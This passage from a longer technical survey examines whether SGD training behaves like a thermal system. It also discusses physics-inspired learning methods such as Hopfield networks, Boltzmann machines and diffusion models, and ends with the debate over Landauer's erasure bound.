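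The same relation holds separately for each principal direction of the valley, using the squared gradient in that direction. Equipartition, in which all directions have the same excess loss, therefore also requires the noise to be equally strong in all of them.

### A language model as a warm body

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the most ambitious thermal account in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*. They picture a language model's loss as a river valley. The weights bounce quickly between steep banks while drifting slowly downstream, where the loss is lower. The bouncing settles into a steady state long before the weights drift far, just as a gas stays in equilibrium while a piston moves slowly.

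They trained the small version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, for 10,000 steps. The learning rate rose to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps, stayed there for 7,000, and fell over the last 1,000 to a final value that varied between runs. Except at the lowest final rates, the loss on held-out text followed a straight line:

loss = 3.145 + 110 × final learning rate

If the learning rate never falls, the second term is 0.066 nats. Liu and colleagues interpret the slope as a heat capacity and use it to count the steep directions. They trained the model with Adam, a variant of SGD that rescales each weight's step, and approximated Adam with a rule that uses only each gradient's sign. Under that rule, each steep direction adds about 0.31ση to the loss. With a measured noise σ of 7 × 10⁻⁵, a slope of 110 implies about 5 million steep directions, or 4% of the weights.

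The 4% figure is inferred from the theory and doesn't test it, because nobody counted the steep directions in another way. The figure also depends on the simplified version of Adam, in which temperature is proportional to σ instead of σ². Quadrupling the batch size would therefore halve the temperature, whereas under SGD it would reduce the temperature to a quarter.

If the learning rate really sets a temperature, the slope also gives an estimate of the learning coefficient, which is a heat capacity too. Five million steep directions imply a coefficient of about 2.5 million, whereas Urdshals and colleagues reported coefficients in the hundreds for Pythia. The models differ, and the temperature was about 3 × 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2 at its highest learning rate but 1/30 for Pythia. Less noise keeps the weights closer to the valley floor, where more directions may look like separate quadratic valleys.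 The two estimates may not conflict, but a network's heat capacity can depend greatly on the measurement method.

The loss stopped following the straight line at low final rates. It was lowest at a final rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁵ and rose again below that. A lower learning rate reduces the noise but also slows the weights down, so if the rate falls too fast, the weights keep some of their earlier spread. Something similar happens when molten glass cools too quickly for its molecules to rearrange. But the learning rate controls both the temperature and the size of a time step, which are separate quantities in physics.

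Liu and colleagues also derived the fastest way to cool. When ηa is small, a step at rate η_t changes the variance by about η_t²σ² − 2aη_t v. The change is zero at η_t = 0, where nothing moves, and also at the old rate, where the weight is already in its steady state. The largest reduction lies halfway between, so the best first move is to halve the rate at once. Repeating the calculation at every step gives

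η_t = (η/2) / (1 + t/t_h), with t_h = 2/(aη)

They confirmed this in a simulated valley with 10,000 directions of equal curvature, where t_h was 10 steps. With unequal curvatures, no single schedule is best, because a direction a hundred times flatter takes a hundred times longer to cool. For language models, they cite other researchers' results, in which decay curves they consider similar to their own did better than linear and cosine ones. Rates that fall as 1/t date back to 1951, when Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro introduced the forerunner of SGD. The sudden halving is a more distinctive prediction, because engineers normally lower the rate smoothly.

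Their theory also predicts that if the valley narrows downstream, the bouncing pushes the weights back towards the wider part, with a force proportional to the learning rate. To look for this force, they compared three learning rates, adjusting the number of steps so that the learning rates summed over each run gave the same total. The loss curves nearly coincided, with slightly lower losses at lower rates. A strong force would have separated them, so the force was weak, at least this early in training.

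### Sharper directions that vary more

Feng and Tu (2020), in *How neural networks find generalizable solutions*, measured how a network's weights varied in individual directions and found the opposite of what equilibrium requires. They trained a small network on handwritten digits until the loss had almost stopped falling, then tracked the 2,500 weights between its two hidden layers over ten passes through the data. For each of the main directions in which the weights moved, they recorded the variance of the weights and the flatness F, which is the width of the region where the loss stays below e (about 2.7) times its minimum.

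In equilibrium, the variance along a direction should grow as the square of its flatness F, so a direction twice as flat should have four times the variance. The measured variance was instead roughly proportional to F⁻⁴, so a direction twice as flat had about one sixteenth the variance. The pattern held for several batch sizes and learning rates.

Feng and Tu attribute this to how the noise arises. Each batch has its own loss surface, whose minimum is slightly offset from that of the average surface. In a steep direction, the same offset produces a larger gradient, so the noise is stronger there. Their calculation reproduces the sign of the effect but gives a scaling of F⁻² instead of F⁻⁴.

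The calculation also assumes that the observation is much shorter than the time the weights need to relax. Even a particle in a real heat bath would not reach the sides of its valley in that time, so its spread would depend more on the strength of the noise than on the shape of the valley. This weakens the comparison with equilibrium but doesn't remove the anomaly. If the noise were equally strong in every direction, a short observation would show equal spreads rather than larger ones in steeper directions.

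In reply, Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2022) argued in *Stochastic Gradient Descent and Anomaly of Variance-flatness Relation in Artificial Neural Networks* that the loss is the wrong energy. Near a minimum, they construct another energy function from the curvature and the noise, and the weights follow a Boltzmann distribution for that energy. This is correct, but it gives little support to the temperature analogy. Any distribution p is a Boltzmann distribution for the energy −T ln p, so no measurement of the weights' spread could contradict the Boltzmann form. The construction is still useful because it separates the average motion into a part that lowers the new energy and a part that circulates at constant energy.

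Xiong and colleagues also failed to find the inverse relation between variance and flatness in their simulations. At a learning rate of 0.1, the variance was larger in flatter directions, as in equilibrium, but it was roughly inversely proportional to the square of the curvature rather than to the curvature itself. They suggest that Feng and Tu's measure of flatness extends too far from the minimum. However, they calculated the curvature from the variance and the noise instead of measuring it directly. This calculation assumes a steady state, which may not hold in the flattest directions.

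Gross, Raulf and Räth (2024), in *Weight fluctuations in (deep) linear neural networks*, derived the inverse relation for a model simple enough to solve, a network with two linear layers trained on artificial data. The relation comes from the coupling between the weights of the two layers, so it does not appear with a single layer.

### Noise that depends on place, and motion in loops

Training noise depends on the weights, whereas a heat bath has the same temperature wherever a particle goes. If a network fits every example perfectly, every example's gradient is zero, so the gradient doesn't vary between batches and the noise vanishes. Gross and colleagues note this for linear networks with more weights than examples. Such a network has zero temperature at its solution, whatever the learning rate.

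The noise also depends on direction. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, found that it is practically absent in about 99% of directions in deep networks. They prove that, under an assumption borrowed from thermodynamics, SGD minimises a free energy

average of Φ − (η/2B) × entropy of the weights

where B is the batch size. But the energy Φ equals the training loss only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. This is a problem for the hypothesis of *SGD as Free Energy Minimization*, which uses the training loss as the energy.

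Uneven noise can also break detailed balance. For example, the loss might have curvature 1 along one weight, plotted horizontally, and curvature 4 along another, plotted vertically. The noise is equally strong in both weights but tends to push them in the same direction at the same time. After a push up and to the right, the vertical weight returns first because its curvature is higher, so the path turns clockwise. The path also turns clockwise after a push down and to the left. A viewer could therefore tell whether a film of the weights was running forwards or backwards, which is impossible for a system in thermal equilibrium.

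The distribution of the two weights does not change, but probability flows steadily around the minimum in what physicists call a persistent current. In this example each weight still has an excess loss of about ησ²/4, so the average loss in each direction agrees with equipartition even though the system is out of equilibrium. The currents disappear only if the noise and the valley have the same principal directions.

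Experiments support this picture. Chaudhari and Soatto trained a small network for 100,000 passes over shrunken images of digits. Its weights made slow periodic movements, which random jostling around a minimum would not produce. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) continued training five image networks after their performance had converged. Their weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed and got steadily further from where they had started. Kunin and colleagues explain this with an exact solution for linear regression, in which momentum gives the weights inertia and they swing back and forth as they spread.

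Most of these calculations replace SGD's steps with continuous motion. Yaida objects that this is inconsistent because the noise disappears as the steps shrink to zero. According to *Phase diagram and eigenvalue dynamics of stochastic gradient descent* (2025), the correct limit shrinks the batch size along with the learning rate. Yaida had already rejected that option as unphysical, since no batch can contain less than one example. The continuous equations often approximate SGD well in practice, but they are not an exact limit of it.

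### The penalty that finite steps add

Another line of work starts from the size of the steps. In the quadratic valley, one step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηa. Sliding down smoothly for the same time multiplies it by e^(−ηa), which is slightly larger. The two nearly agree if the smooth motion follows a different loss:

L + (η/4)|∇L|²

For ηa = 0.2, a step leaves 0.800 of the distance, compared with 0.819 for smooth motion on the original loss and 0.803 for smooth motion on the new loss. When batches are random, the penalty becomes η/4 times the mean squared batch gradient, which includes the noise. SGD therefore tends to drift towards weights on which the batches agree, somewhat as particles suspended in a fluid usually drift towards its cooler parts.

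*Neural Thermodynamics* (Ziyin, Xu and Chuang, 2025) calls the penalty an effective entropy and shows how it selects among solutions with equal loss. Suppose a network's output depends only on the product of two weights. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) then have the same loss. Each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, so the squared gradient is about 50 times larger at (10, 0.1), and the penalty pushes the network towards (1, 1). A Boltzmann distribution based on the loss alone would make the two settings equally likely. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reaches a related conclusion, that SGD ends up in a small subspace when the loss has this kind of symmetry.

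In deep ReLU networks without weight decay, the penalty makes the mean squared gradient, summed over a layer's weights, the same for every layer. Ziyin and colleagues present this as equipartition out of equilibrium. The resemblance is partial, because the equal shares go to whole layers, regardless of size, rather than to individual degrees of freedom. A weight in a layer of a thousand weights therefore has, on average, a thousand times the squared gradient of a weight in a layer of a million.

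The theory also casts doubt on the idea that SGD naturally prefers flat regions, where a network's weights take fewer bits to describe. Consider a two-layer linear network that learns to copy two numbers, with random errors in the labels. If both labels have equally large errors, SGD finds the flattest solution. If the error variance of one label is a hundredth of the other's, the formula in *Neural Thermodynamics* gives a solution 2.3 times sharper than the flattest one, and if it is a ten-thousandth, 18 times sharper. Feng and Tu had suggested that strong noise in steep directions drives SGD towards flat minima, but in this model, whether SGD finds a flat minimum depends on the data.

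In a later paper, *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (2026), Ziyin, Ren and colleagues connect the same penalty to the direction of time. After a step down the valley, a step backwards multiplies the distance by 1 + ηa, so with ηa = 0.2 the weight ends up at 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96 of its original distance. The missing 4% is one measure of irreversibility. They define three others, one based on entropy production, and prove that for small steps all four lead to (η/4)|g|², where g is the update before multiplication by η.

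An SGD step usually has no possible reverse, which makes its entropy production infinite. To get a finite value, Ziyin and colleagues add artificial noise, rescale the result and let the noise shrink to zero. The "heat" that remains is a property of the algorithm, not the heat a chip gives off. Numerical analysts already knew the squared-gradient penalty, so the theorem gives a known formula a thermodynamic interpretation.

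The same paper warns against calling the learning rate a temperature, because the learning rate controls the systematic motion as well as the random motion, and raising it can make training less noisy. The paper demonstrates this with a small Transformer trained to reverse sequences of 16 symbols, with 5% of the target symbols replaced at random. After up to 1,000 steps, the learning rate was then multiplied or divided by five. The updates fluctuated less at the higher rate. In a perceptron, they fluctuated more at the higher rate, as is usual.

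*Neural Thermodynamics* reports a similar effect in reverse. The gradients of a ResNet18 image network grew when the learning rate dropped after 100 passes through CIFAR-10. The paper's claim that only its theory can explain this seems too strong, because the force in Liu and colleagues' river valley also weakens when the rate drops, which could let the weights move into a narrower part of the valley.

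### Where each account works

Both accounts are consistent with Yaida's relation, in which the excess loss is η/4 times the mean squared gradient, where η is the learning rate. In the thermal account, the squared gradient is nearly constant, so the excess loss rises with η. Ziyin and colleagues expect the squared gradient to fall as η rises, because the penalty moves the network to parameters with less gradient noise. If a fivefold increase in η reduced the squared gradient to a tenth of its value, the excess loss would halve.

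The thermal account therefore suits a network that stays in one valley. A perceptron has only one valley. GPT-2 had several, but the final drop in its learning rate lasted only 1,000 steps, probably too few for it to move far along the river. The noise is also unlikely to vanish in a language model, because no model can predict human text with certainty. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent-like relaxation is equivalent to Metropolis dynamics in discrete optimization* (2023), a temperature set by the batch size similarly described an SGD-like algorithm well on discrete problems, because the algorithm nearly satisfied detailed balance.

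The penalty matters more over longer periods, in networks with many equally good solutions. After a drop in the learning rate, the thermal account predicts that the fluctuations shrink within roughly 1/(ηa) steps and stay small. Under the other account, the fluctuations can grow again later, as the weights move into sharper regions that the higher rate had kept them out of. Measuring the loss and the gradient noise at every step after the drop would show whether and when one regime gives way to the other.

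Training on the whole dataset at every step separates the two accounts more cleanly. Without batch noise, the temperature is zero, so the learning rate should not affect which solution training finds, provided the steps are small enough to be stable. But the penalty (η/4)|∇L|² remains and should still favour some solutions over others. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) accordingly lists large batches among the cases where the usual formula for the temperature fails.

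Some training runs never reach a steady state, so neither equipartition nor Yaida's relation applies to them. Without weight decay, a network that classifies its training examples correctly can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, which makes its answers more confident. This is why the weights in Feng and Tu's network drifted steadily in the direction of largest movement.

In a body at equilibrium, every thermometer gives the same reading, but researchers have not agreed on how to define temperature for SGD. *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics* (2025) lists several definitions besides learning rate over batch size, including one with a separate temperature for each layer. Feng and Tu's data would give a different temperature for each direction, with steep directions, where the spread is large, hotter than flat ones,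 where it is small.

The two accounts also disagree about escapes over barriers. At a fixed temperature, the time to escape grows exponentially with the barrier's height in loss. Huang and Deng report a calculation by Mori and colleagues for networks trained on squared error, in which the noise grows with the loss and the escape rate depends on the difference in log loss between the bottom and top of the barrier. Loss rises by the same amount from 0.01 to 0.02 as from 1.00 to 1.01, but the first rise is about 70 times larger in log loss. If this carries over to grokking, a network with a very low training loss would be much harder to dislodge than the barrier's height in loss suggests.

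## Learning methods taken from physics, from Boltzmann machines to diffusion models

Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training has a temperature. But a few learning methods contain equations from physics because their inventors modeled them on physical systems. People who argue that physics and learning have something deep in common often point to these methods.

### Memories as low-energy states

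The oldest of them comes from spin glasses, alloys in which some pairs of magnetic atoms tend to point the same way and others tend to point in opposite directions. As Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) recounts, nobody found a use for the materials, but in 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used their theory to build a network that stores and recalls memories. Each neuron sᵢ is either +1 or −1, like an atom pointing up or down, and the network has an energy

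E(s) = −Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of neurons. To store a pattern ξ, one sets each weight wᵢⱼ to the product ξᵢξⱼ. To store several patterns, one adds up their products.

Suppose 100 neurons store one pattern. In that pattern every pair contributes −1, so the energy is −4,950. A damaged copy with ten wrong neurons has an energy of −3,150. Correcting one of them lowers the energy to −3,312, while spoiling a further neuron raises it to −2,992. A network that flips a neuron only when this lowers the energy will therefore repair the pattern. (It can also settle into the exact opposite of the pattern, which has the same energy, just as a magnet can point either way.)

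Physicists could then apply their methods to memory. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the replica method to calculate that recall of random patterns breaks down at about 0.14 stored patterns per neuron, close to the 0.15 Hopfield had found in simulations.

### The Boltzmann machine

Also in 1985, David Ackley, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski published a noisy version that learns a distribution from examples. Its neurons flip at random, so that in the long run each state has the probability e^(−E(s))/Z, the Boltzmann distribution with kT set to 1. Training raises the average log-probability of the data:

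average of ln p(s) = −(average of E over the data) − ln Z

The derivative of −E with respect to wᵢⱼ is sᵢsⱼ. The derivative of ln Z is Σ sᵢsⱼ e^(−E(s))/Z, which is the average of sᵢsⱼ when the machine runs freely. The slope for each weight is therefore

(average of sᵢsⱼ over the data) − (average of sᵢsⱼ without data)

If two neurons take the same value more often in the data than when the machine runs freely, the weight between them should rise. Most Boltzmann machines also have hidden neurons, which do not appear in the data. For these, the average over the data is measured by holding the visible neurons at a training example while the hidden ones fluctuate.

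In a network of two neurons that agree in three examples out of four, the first average is 0.5 and the second is tanh w. Learning stops when the two are equal, at w = 0.549. The energy gap between disagreeing and agreeing is then 2w = ln 3 in units of kT, the same as for the magnetic particle that reproduces the biased coin.

A real magnet with these couplings would have the same distribution, so the same equation describes the machine and the magnet. Training was still difficult, because the second average requires the machine to reach equilibrium after every change in the weights. Hinton later introduced contrastive divergence, which starts the machine at the data and runs it for only a few steps. Salazar (2017), in *Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, studied machines with links only between visible and hidden neurons. He related contrastive divergence to quantities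 from non-equilibrium physics and, in a simulation, confirmed a theorem about heat fluctuations. That result was almost guaranteed, because the theorem holds for any process with detailed balance, which the machine has by construction.

Hopfield and Hinton received the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that included the Hopfield network and the Boltzmann machine. The prize reflects the methods' origins in physics, but engineers train today's large language models without the equilibrium sampling used to train Boltzmann machines.

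### Destroying data and reversing the damage

Diffusion models, which now generate most synthetic images, are the more important case. *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues, 2015) introduced them.

1. Take a training image and repeatedly shrink its pixel values slightly while adding a little random noise. With a common later choice of 1,000 steps, each pixel keeps about 0.6% of its original value, and the rest is noise.
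2. Train a network to undo single steps. When the steps are small, the reverse of a step that adds Gaussian noise is also nearly Gaussian, so the network only needs to predict its mean and, in some versions, its spread.
3. To generate a new image, start from pure noise and apply the learned reverse steps one after another.

Suppose the "images" are single numbers, −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Given a noisy value x, the best guess of the clean number is tanh(x/σ²). At x = 0.5 the guess is 0.46 when σ = 1 and 0.96 when σ = 0.5, so with the weaker noise the reverse process moves firmly towards +1.

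### What came from thermodynamics

To train the network, one needs the probability it gives to an image x₀, but many paths lead from noise to the same image. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues took their solution from the Jarzynski equality. This result lets physicists find the free energy difference between two states by repeating a fast, wasteful process many times and averaging e^(−work/kT). The counterpart for a diffusion model is an average over noising paths:

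p(x₀) = average of p(path) / q(path | x₀)

Here q is the probability of the path when noise is added, and p is the probability that the model follows it in reverse. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, which gives a bound that a computer can evaluate:

ln p(x₀) ≥ average of ln [p(path) / q(path | x₀)]

Averaging over the data and changing the sign turns this into a code length:

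code length bound = H(data) + D(noising paths ‖ model's paths)

Training cannot change the first term, so it reduces the second, the relative entropy between the noising process and the learned reversal. In one experiment the data were strings of 20 digits with a 1 in every fifth place. There are five such strings, so their entropy is 2.322 bits. The trained model's bound was 2.414 bits, so the relative entropy was about 0.09 bits.

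This mismatch resembles entropy production, which also compares a process with its reverse, but in physics the same forces act in both directions. Ink spreads through water and never gathers again, so its entropy production is positive. A diffusion model adds a learned force to the reverse process. If that force is perfect, the mismatch is zero, even though the same noising process would be irreversible for ink. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) notes that physical entropy production times temperature is the heat a process wastes. The mismatch of a diffusion model doesn't measure heat.

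A thermodynamic process loses more free energy when it runs too fast, which suggested that the speed of the noising should matter too. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues therefore trained the noise schedule along with the network, but noted in a footnote that a fixed schedule seemed to work just as well.

### The same method without thermodynamics

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues acknowledge that their bound parallels the one used in variational Bayesian methods. If the noisy versions of an image take the place of a network's weights, the code length bound is a variational free energy. The bits-back argument then applies to it, with the noising process as a fixed rule for choosing the hidden part of the message.

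Another derivation starts from removing noise. Train a network to guess the clean image from a noisy one x, with the squared error as the loss. The best possible guess is the average of all clean images that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. Differentiating the density of noisy images then gives

slope of ln p(x) = (best guess − x) / σ²

This slope is the score, the direction in which noisy images become more probable. In 2005, Aapo Hyvärinen proposed fitting the score instead of the probability, because Z does not depend on x and so drops out of the score. His method, score matching, avoids the sum that made Boltzmann machines slow. Brian Anderson had shown in 1982 that the score is all one needs to run a diffusion process backwards. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon built an image generator from score matching in 2019, and a year later Jonathan Ho and colleagues showed that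 a diffusion model trained to predict the added noise could produce excellent images.

This route does use some physics, because Song and Ermon sampled with an equation that Paul Langevin wrote in 1908 for particles in a fluid. They used it only as an algorithm, though, and the derivation doesn't require anything to have a temperature. Although the idea for the method came from physics in 2015, probability theory is enough to explain why it works, since small steps are easy to reverse and regression finds averages.

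Ding, Quan and Tu (2026), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models*, try to extend the physical account. For each noising path they define s = ln [q(path)/p(path)], with q now including the probability of the starting image, and prove that the average of s is exactly proportional to the score-matching loss. They also show that the average of e^(−s) is 1, a fluctuation theorem like those for small physical systems. This theorem must hold, because e^(−s) is p/q, and averaging p/q over q adds up the probabilities p. Their badly trained models satisfied it as well as the good ones did.

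The variance of s was more useful because it shows how unevenly a model covers its data. In their test with eight equally common clusters, their formula gives a variance of 0.015 if one cluster receives 9% of the samples instead of 12.5%, and 1.23 if it receives only 0.5%. Two models with about the same average loss can therefore differ greatly in variance if one of them generates too few samples from a cluster.

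Ding and colleagues also predicted that the link Feng and Tu had described between steep directions and strong gradient noise should hold in any network design. In a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, the noise rose roughly in proportion to the curvature across layers, but more slowly within each layer. The prediction could have failed, but it also follows from a standard identity in estimation theory. For a model that fits its data exactly, the curvature of the log loss equals the covariance of its gradients.

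### When an image commits to a class

The distribution of noisy values in the example with −1 and +1 also changes suddenly. It has a single hump around zero when σ is above 1, and two humps when σ is below 1. The peaks satisfy x = tanh(x/σ²), the textbook equation for the magnetisation of a simple magnet at temperature σ². As the noise falls, the value moves toward either −1 or +1, just as a simple magnet comes to point up or down as it cools.

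Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, turned this into a prediction for real images. In their version the original signal shrinks as e^(−t) while noise fills the gap. If the data form two classes, the largest variance Λ in any direction mostly reflects the difference between them. The noise hides this difference when Λe^(−2t) falls to about 1, so a generated image should commit to a class near

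t = ½ ln Λ

| Images, two classes each | Λ | Predicted time | Signal left at that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 16 × 16 pixels | 3.05 | 0.56 | 57% |
| MNIST | 7.66 | 1.02 | 36% |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | 12.11 | 1.25 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 24% |
| LSUN | 60.52 | 2.05 | 13% |

The researchers tested the prediction by stopping the generation of an image partway through, continuing it twice with different noise, and recording how often both copies ended in the same class. This share rose from one half to one as they stopped later. When they divided time by the predicted value, the curves for the five datasets nearly coincided. The cut-off of exactly 1 is a convention, so the test is whether one formula orders and spaces the datasets correctly, which it did. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derived similar criteria for data made of discrete symbols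 and found that they agreed with experiments on real data.

Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, studied all ten classes of CIFAR-10 by pausing 320 images at 12 noise levels and restarting each one 12 times. The choice between vehicle and animal was settled at about twice the noise level at which the choice of a particular animal was settled. The classes separated less symmetrically than in the magnet. When one class is more common, the single hump drifts towards it and the other class appears later as a new hump. The second hump can then appear at a different time from when an image's class is settled, and *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) lists several definitions of the transition time that need not agree.

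An older model, DDPM, committed to a class about 20% later than its training data implied. Khilar could measure this error because, in a perfect model, the chance that a half-finished image ends as a horse equals the Bayesian probability that it came from adding noise to a picture of a horse. The timing of commitment therefore follows from Bayes's rule, without the comparison to magnets. *Speciation in score-based diffusion as a partition problem* (2026) connects commitment to older methods that find clusters by blurring data.

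Whether the event is a phase transition depends partly on the variable used to track the noise. In *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models*, Handke, Stančević and colleagues (2026) measured the remaining uncertainty about the class, which falls fastest around the predicted time. In the time variable t, the fall takes a fixed interval around ½ ln d, where d is the number of values in an image, so it looks sharper as d grows. On a scale of noise strength, the interval widens in proportion to √d and the fall never sharpens. The noisy images are the same in both cases, apart from an overall scaling. The measure is useful on either scale. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a request for blue walls took effect at higher noise than a request for a cat, as expected if broad features come first.

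### When a model memorises

A diffusion model that learned the score of its training set perfectly would reproduce the training images. Biroli and colleagues compare this collapse to the freezing of a glass, with training images in place of the frozen arrangements. For data with variance 1 spread evenly over d dimensions, each path is drawn to one training image from the time

t = ½ ln [1 + 1/(n^(2/d) − 1)]

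where n is the number of images. Delaying the collapse until t = 0.1 for 3,072 values per image would take about 10^1139 images. Real models generate new images after training on far fewer, so they can't be learning that score exactly.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found that whether a diffusion model memorises its training data depends partly on how long it is trained. They trained networks with 4 million weights on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The networks began generating good new faces after about 100,000 steps, regardless of the number of photographs. They began copying training photographs after about 300 steps per photograph in the training set. With 1,000 photographs, the model therefore generalises without copying between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps, and with 10,000 photographs this window extends to about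 3 million. This is the opposite order from grokking, in which networks memorise before they generalise.

The delay still grew in proportion to the dataset when every step used all the photographs, so it can't be explained just by each photograph appearing less often in a larger dataset. Bonnaire and colleagues solved a simplified network using the replica method and other tools, and found the same two time scales. The network learns the broad features of the score quickly because all samples share them, while the fine detail around individual images takes longer to learn as the number of images grows. The theory explains why the delay is proportional to the size of the dataset, but the figure of 300 comes from the experiment.

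### Stirring the noise

Physicists also know that breaking detailed balance can bring a system to equilibrium faster. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (Lu and Tang, 2026) adds a rotating force to the noising process that leaves its final distribution unchanged. Without the rotation, the slowest direction limits how quickly the starting point stops affecting the process. With the best rotation, the overall rate is the average of the rates in all directions. If two directions relax at rates 1 and 9, the rotation raises the overall rate from 1 to 5, because it keeps turning displacements in the slow direction into the fast one.

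Lu and Tang predicted that the rotation would speed up commitment to a class but not change when samples collapse onto training data, since a rotation doesn't change how fast volumes shrink. Simulations matched both predictions. A simple rotation sped up commitment more than the "optimal" one, which is best only at long times. However, the tests used artificial data from two Gaussian clusters, and the speedup is in the equation's time, not computing time. A sampler may need smaller steps to follow a stronger rotation, and Lu and Tang leave a comparison using equal amounts of computation to future work.

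### The argument from fruitfulness

Ideas about magnets and heat have repeatedly produced good learning methods, but this success is evidence only for the similarities between learning and physics that the methods rely on. A comparison can lead to a correct conclusion and still be wrong in other respects. In 1824, for example, Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a waterwheel, with heat falling from hot to cold as water falls from high to low. This led him to conclude, correctly, that the best possible efficiency depends only on the two temperatures. But he also assumed that as much heat leaves the engine as enters it, as with water in a waterwheel, which is false because the engine turns some of the heat into work.

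Deriving diffusion models requires random steps, their reversal and averages over paths, and the Boltzmann machine requires probabilities of the form e^(−E)/Z. Physics and learning both use these tools, so the success isn't a coincidence, but the tools are part of probability theory, and neither derivation needs heat or the conservation of energy. The argument is also based only on successes. The trained noise schedule of 2015 turned out to be unnecessary, and nobody has kept a list of the physical analogies that didn't produce useful methods.

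The commitment times are better evidence than the origin of the method. They follow in principle from Bayes's rule, but the rule gives no reason to expect that a single variance is enough to estimate them. Biroli and colleagues derived that result from an expansion that physicists use for magnets, and measurements on five sets of images could have contradicted it but did not. This supports the view that very large collections of variables behave alike, whether the variables describe atoms or pixels. Evidence that learning has a specifically thermodynamic structure would have to come from a prediction that depends on heat or work.

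## The least energy that training must use

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of memory must release at least kT ln 2 of heat into the surroundings, which is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. Training a network overwrites enormous numbers of bits, so Landauer's bound is the obvious place to look for the least energy that learning requires.

### Why erasure gives off heat

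Leo Szilard imagined a simple memory in 1929. A box at temperature T contains a single gas molecule and has a partition in the middle. The memory holds a 0 if the molecule is on the left and a 1 if it is on the right. To erase it, someone removes the partition and slowly pushes a piston in from the right until the molecule is confined to the left half. The pressure of one molecule is kT/V, so compressing it from volume V to V/2 takes

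W = ∫ (kT/V′) dV′ = kT ln 2

The molecule's average energy depends only on the temperature, so all of this work leaves the box as heat.

A more general argument uses the second law. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, and after erasure it has none. Since total entropy cannot fall, the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this requires at least kT ln 2 of heat.

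The argument involves two kinds of reversibility. A computation is logically reversible if its output determines its input. A process is thermodynamically reversible if it creates no entropy overall. Swapping 0 and 1 is logically reversible, though a real circuit wastes energy doing it. Erasing a random bit is logically irreversible, but according to the second-law argument, a slow enough erasure creates no entropy. It moves k ln 2 of entropy from the memory into the surroundings, so it still releases heat.

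### Objections, replies and experiments

The philosopher of physics John Norton has disputed this reasoning since the 1990s. The molecule is always on one definite side, and in *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) denies that not knowing which side adds to its thermodynamic entropy. He still derives a minimum of k ln 2 for an erasure that leaves no trace of the old bit in the surroundings, but he does so from volumes of phase space, so the minimum doesn't depend on how probable a 0 was. On the informational view, a bit that is 0 three times in four has an entropy of only 0.811 bits, so erasing it should release an average of 2.33 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Norton knows of no single procedure that would achieve this.

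*Shakin' All Over* (Myrvold 2020) describes a method that seems to provide one. The particle in the box is charged, and an electric field is slowly turned up until a particle free to cross the box would spend three quarters of its time on the left. Removing the partition then leaves the probabilities unchanged, so it wastes no work. A stronger field moves the particle to the left, where a new partition traps it. The steps are the same whichever side the particle started on.

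A device designed for equally likely bits would release the full 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat for each of these biased bits. The excess heat, 5.4 × 10⁻²² joules, is kT ln 2 times 0.189 bits, the relative entropy between the biased and fair distributions. A sender who codes the biased coin as if it were fair wastes the same 0.189 bits per flip. This excess heat is the simplest case of Wolpert's mismatch cost.

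Norton's other main objection, in *The End of the Thermodynamics of Computation*, is that thermal fluctuations prevent any reversible process from reaching completion at the scale of molecules. A process moves forward reliably only if it creates entropy, and making the final state 20 times as likely as the initial one takes 3k of entropy, more than four times k ln 2. By the same formula, a failure rate of one in 10¹⁵ takes about 35k, or 50 times Landauer's minimum. Myrvold replies that the bound applies to averages. If the field changes slowly enough, the average heat gets arbitrarily close to the reversible value, however much individual runs vary.

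Much of this disagreement is about whether to count the machinery. Myrvold treats the field as set from outside by an operator, whereas Norton counts the whole apparatus, which must also move reliably through its steps. One machine could perhaps drive billions of bits at once, which would reduce the energy it uses per bit. Either way, Norton's argument would put the minimum energy for erasure above Landauer's figure, so that figure would still hold as a lower limit.

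James Ladyman and colleagues defended the bound in 2007 by imagining an engine that inserts the partition, records which side the molecule is on, lets the molecule push the partition back to produce kT ln 2 of work, and then erases the record. If erasure took less than kT ln 2 of work, the engine could turn heat into work for ever. Norton (2011) replied in *Waiting for Landauer* that the steps this proof allows can also make a device that breaks the second law, so the proof's assumptions are inconsistent. Ladyman and Robertson (2013) rejected that charge in *Landauer Defended*. Myrvold's own proof starts from statistical mechanics and doesn't assume that reversible steps are available.

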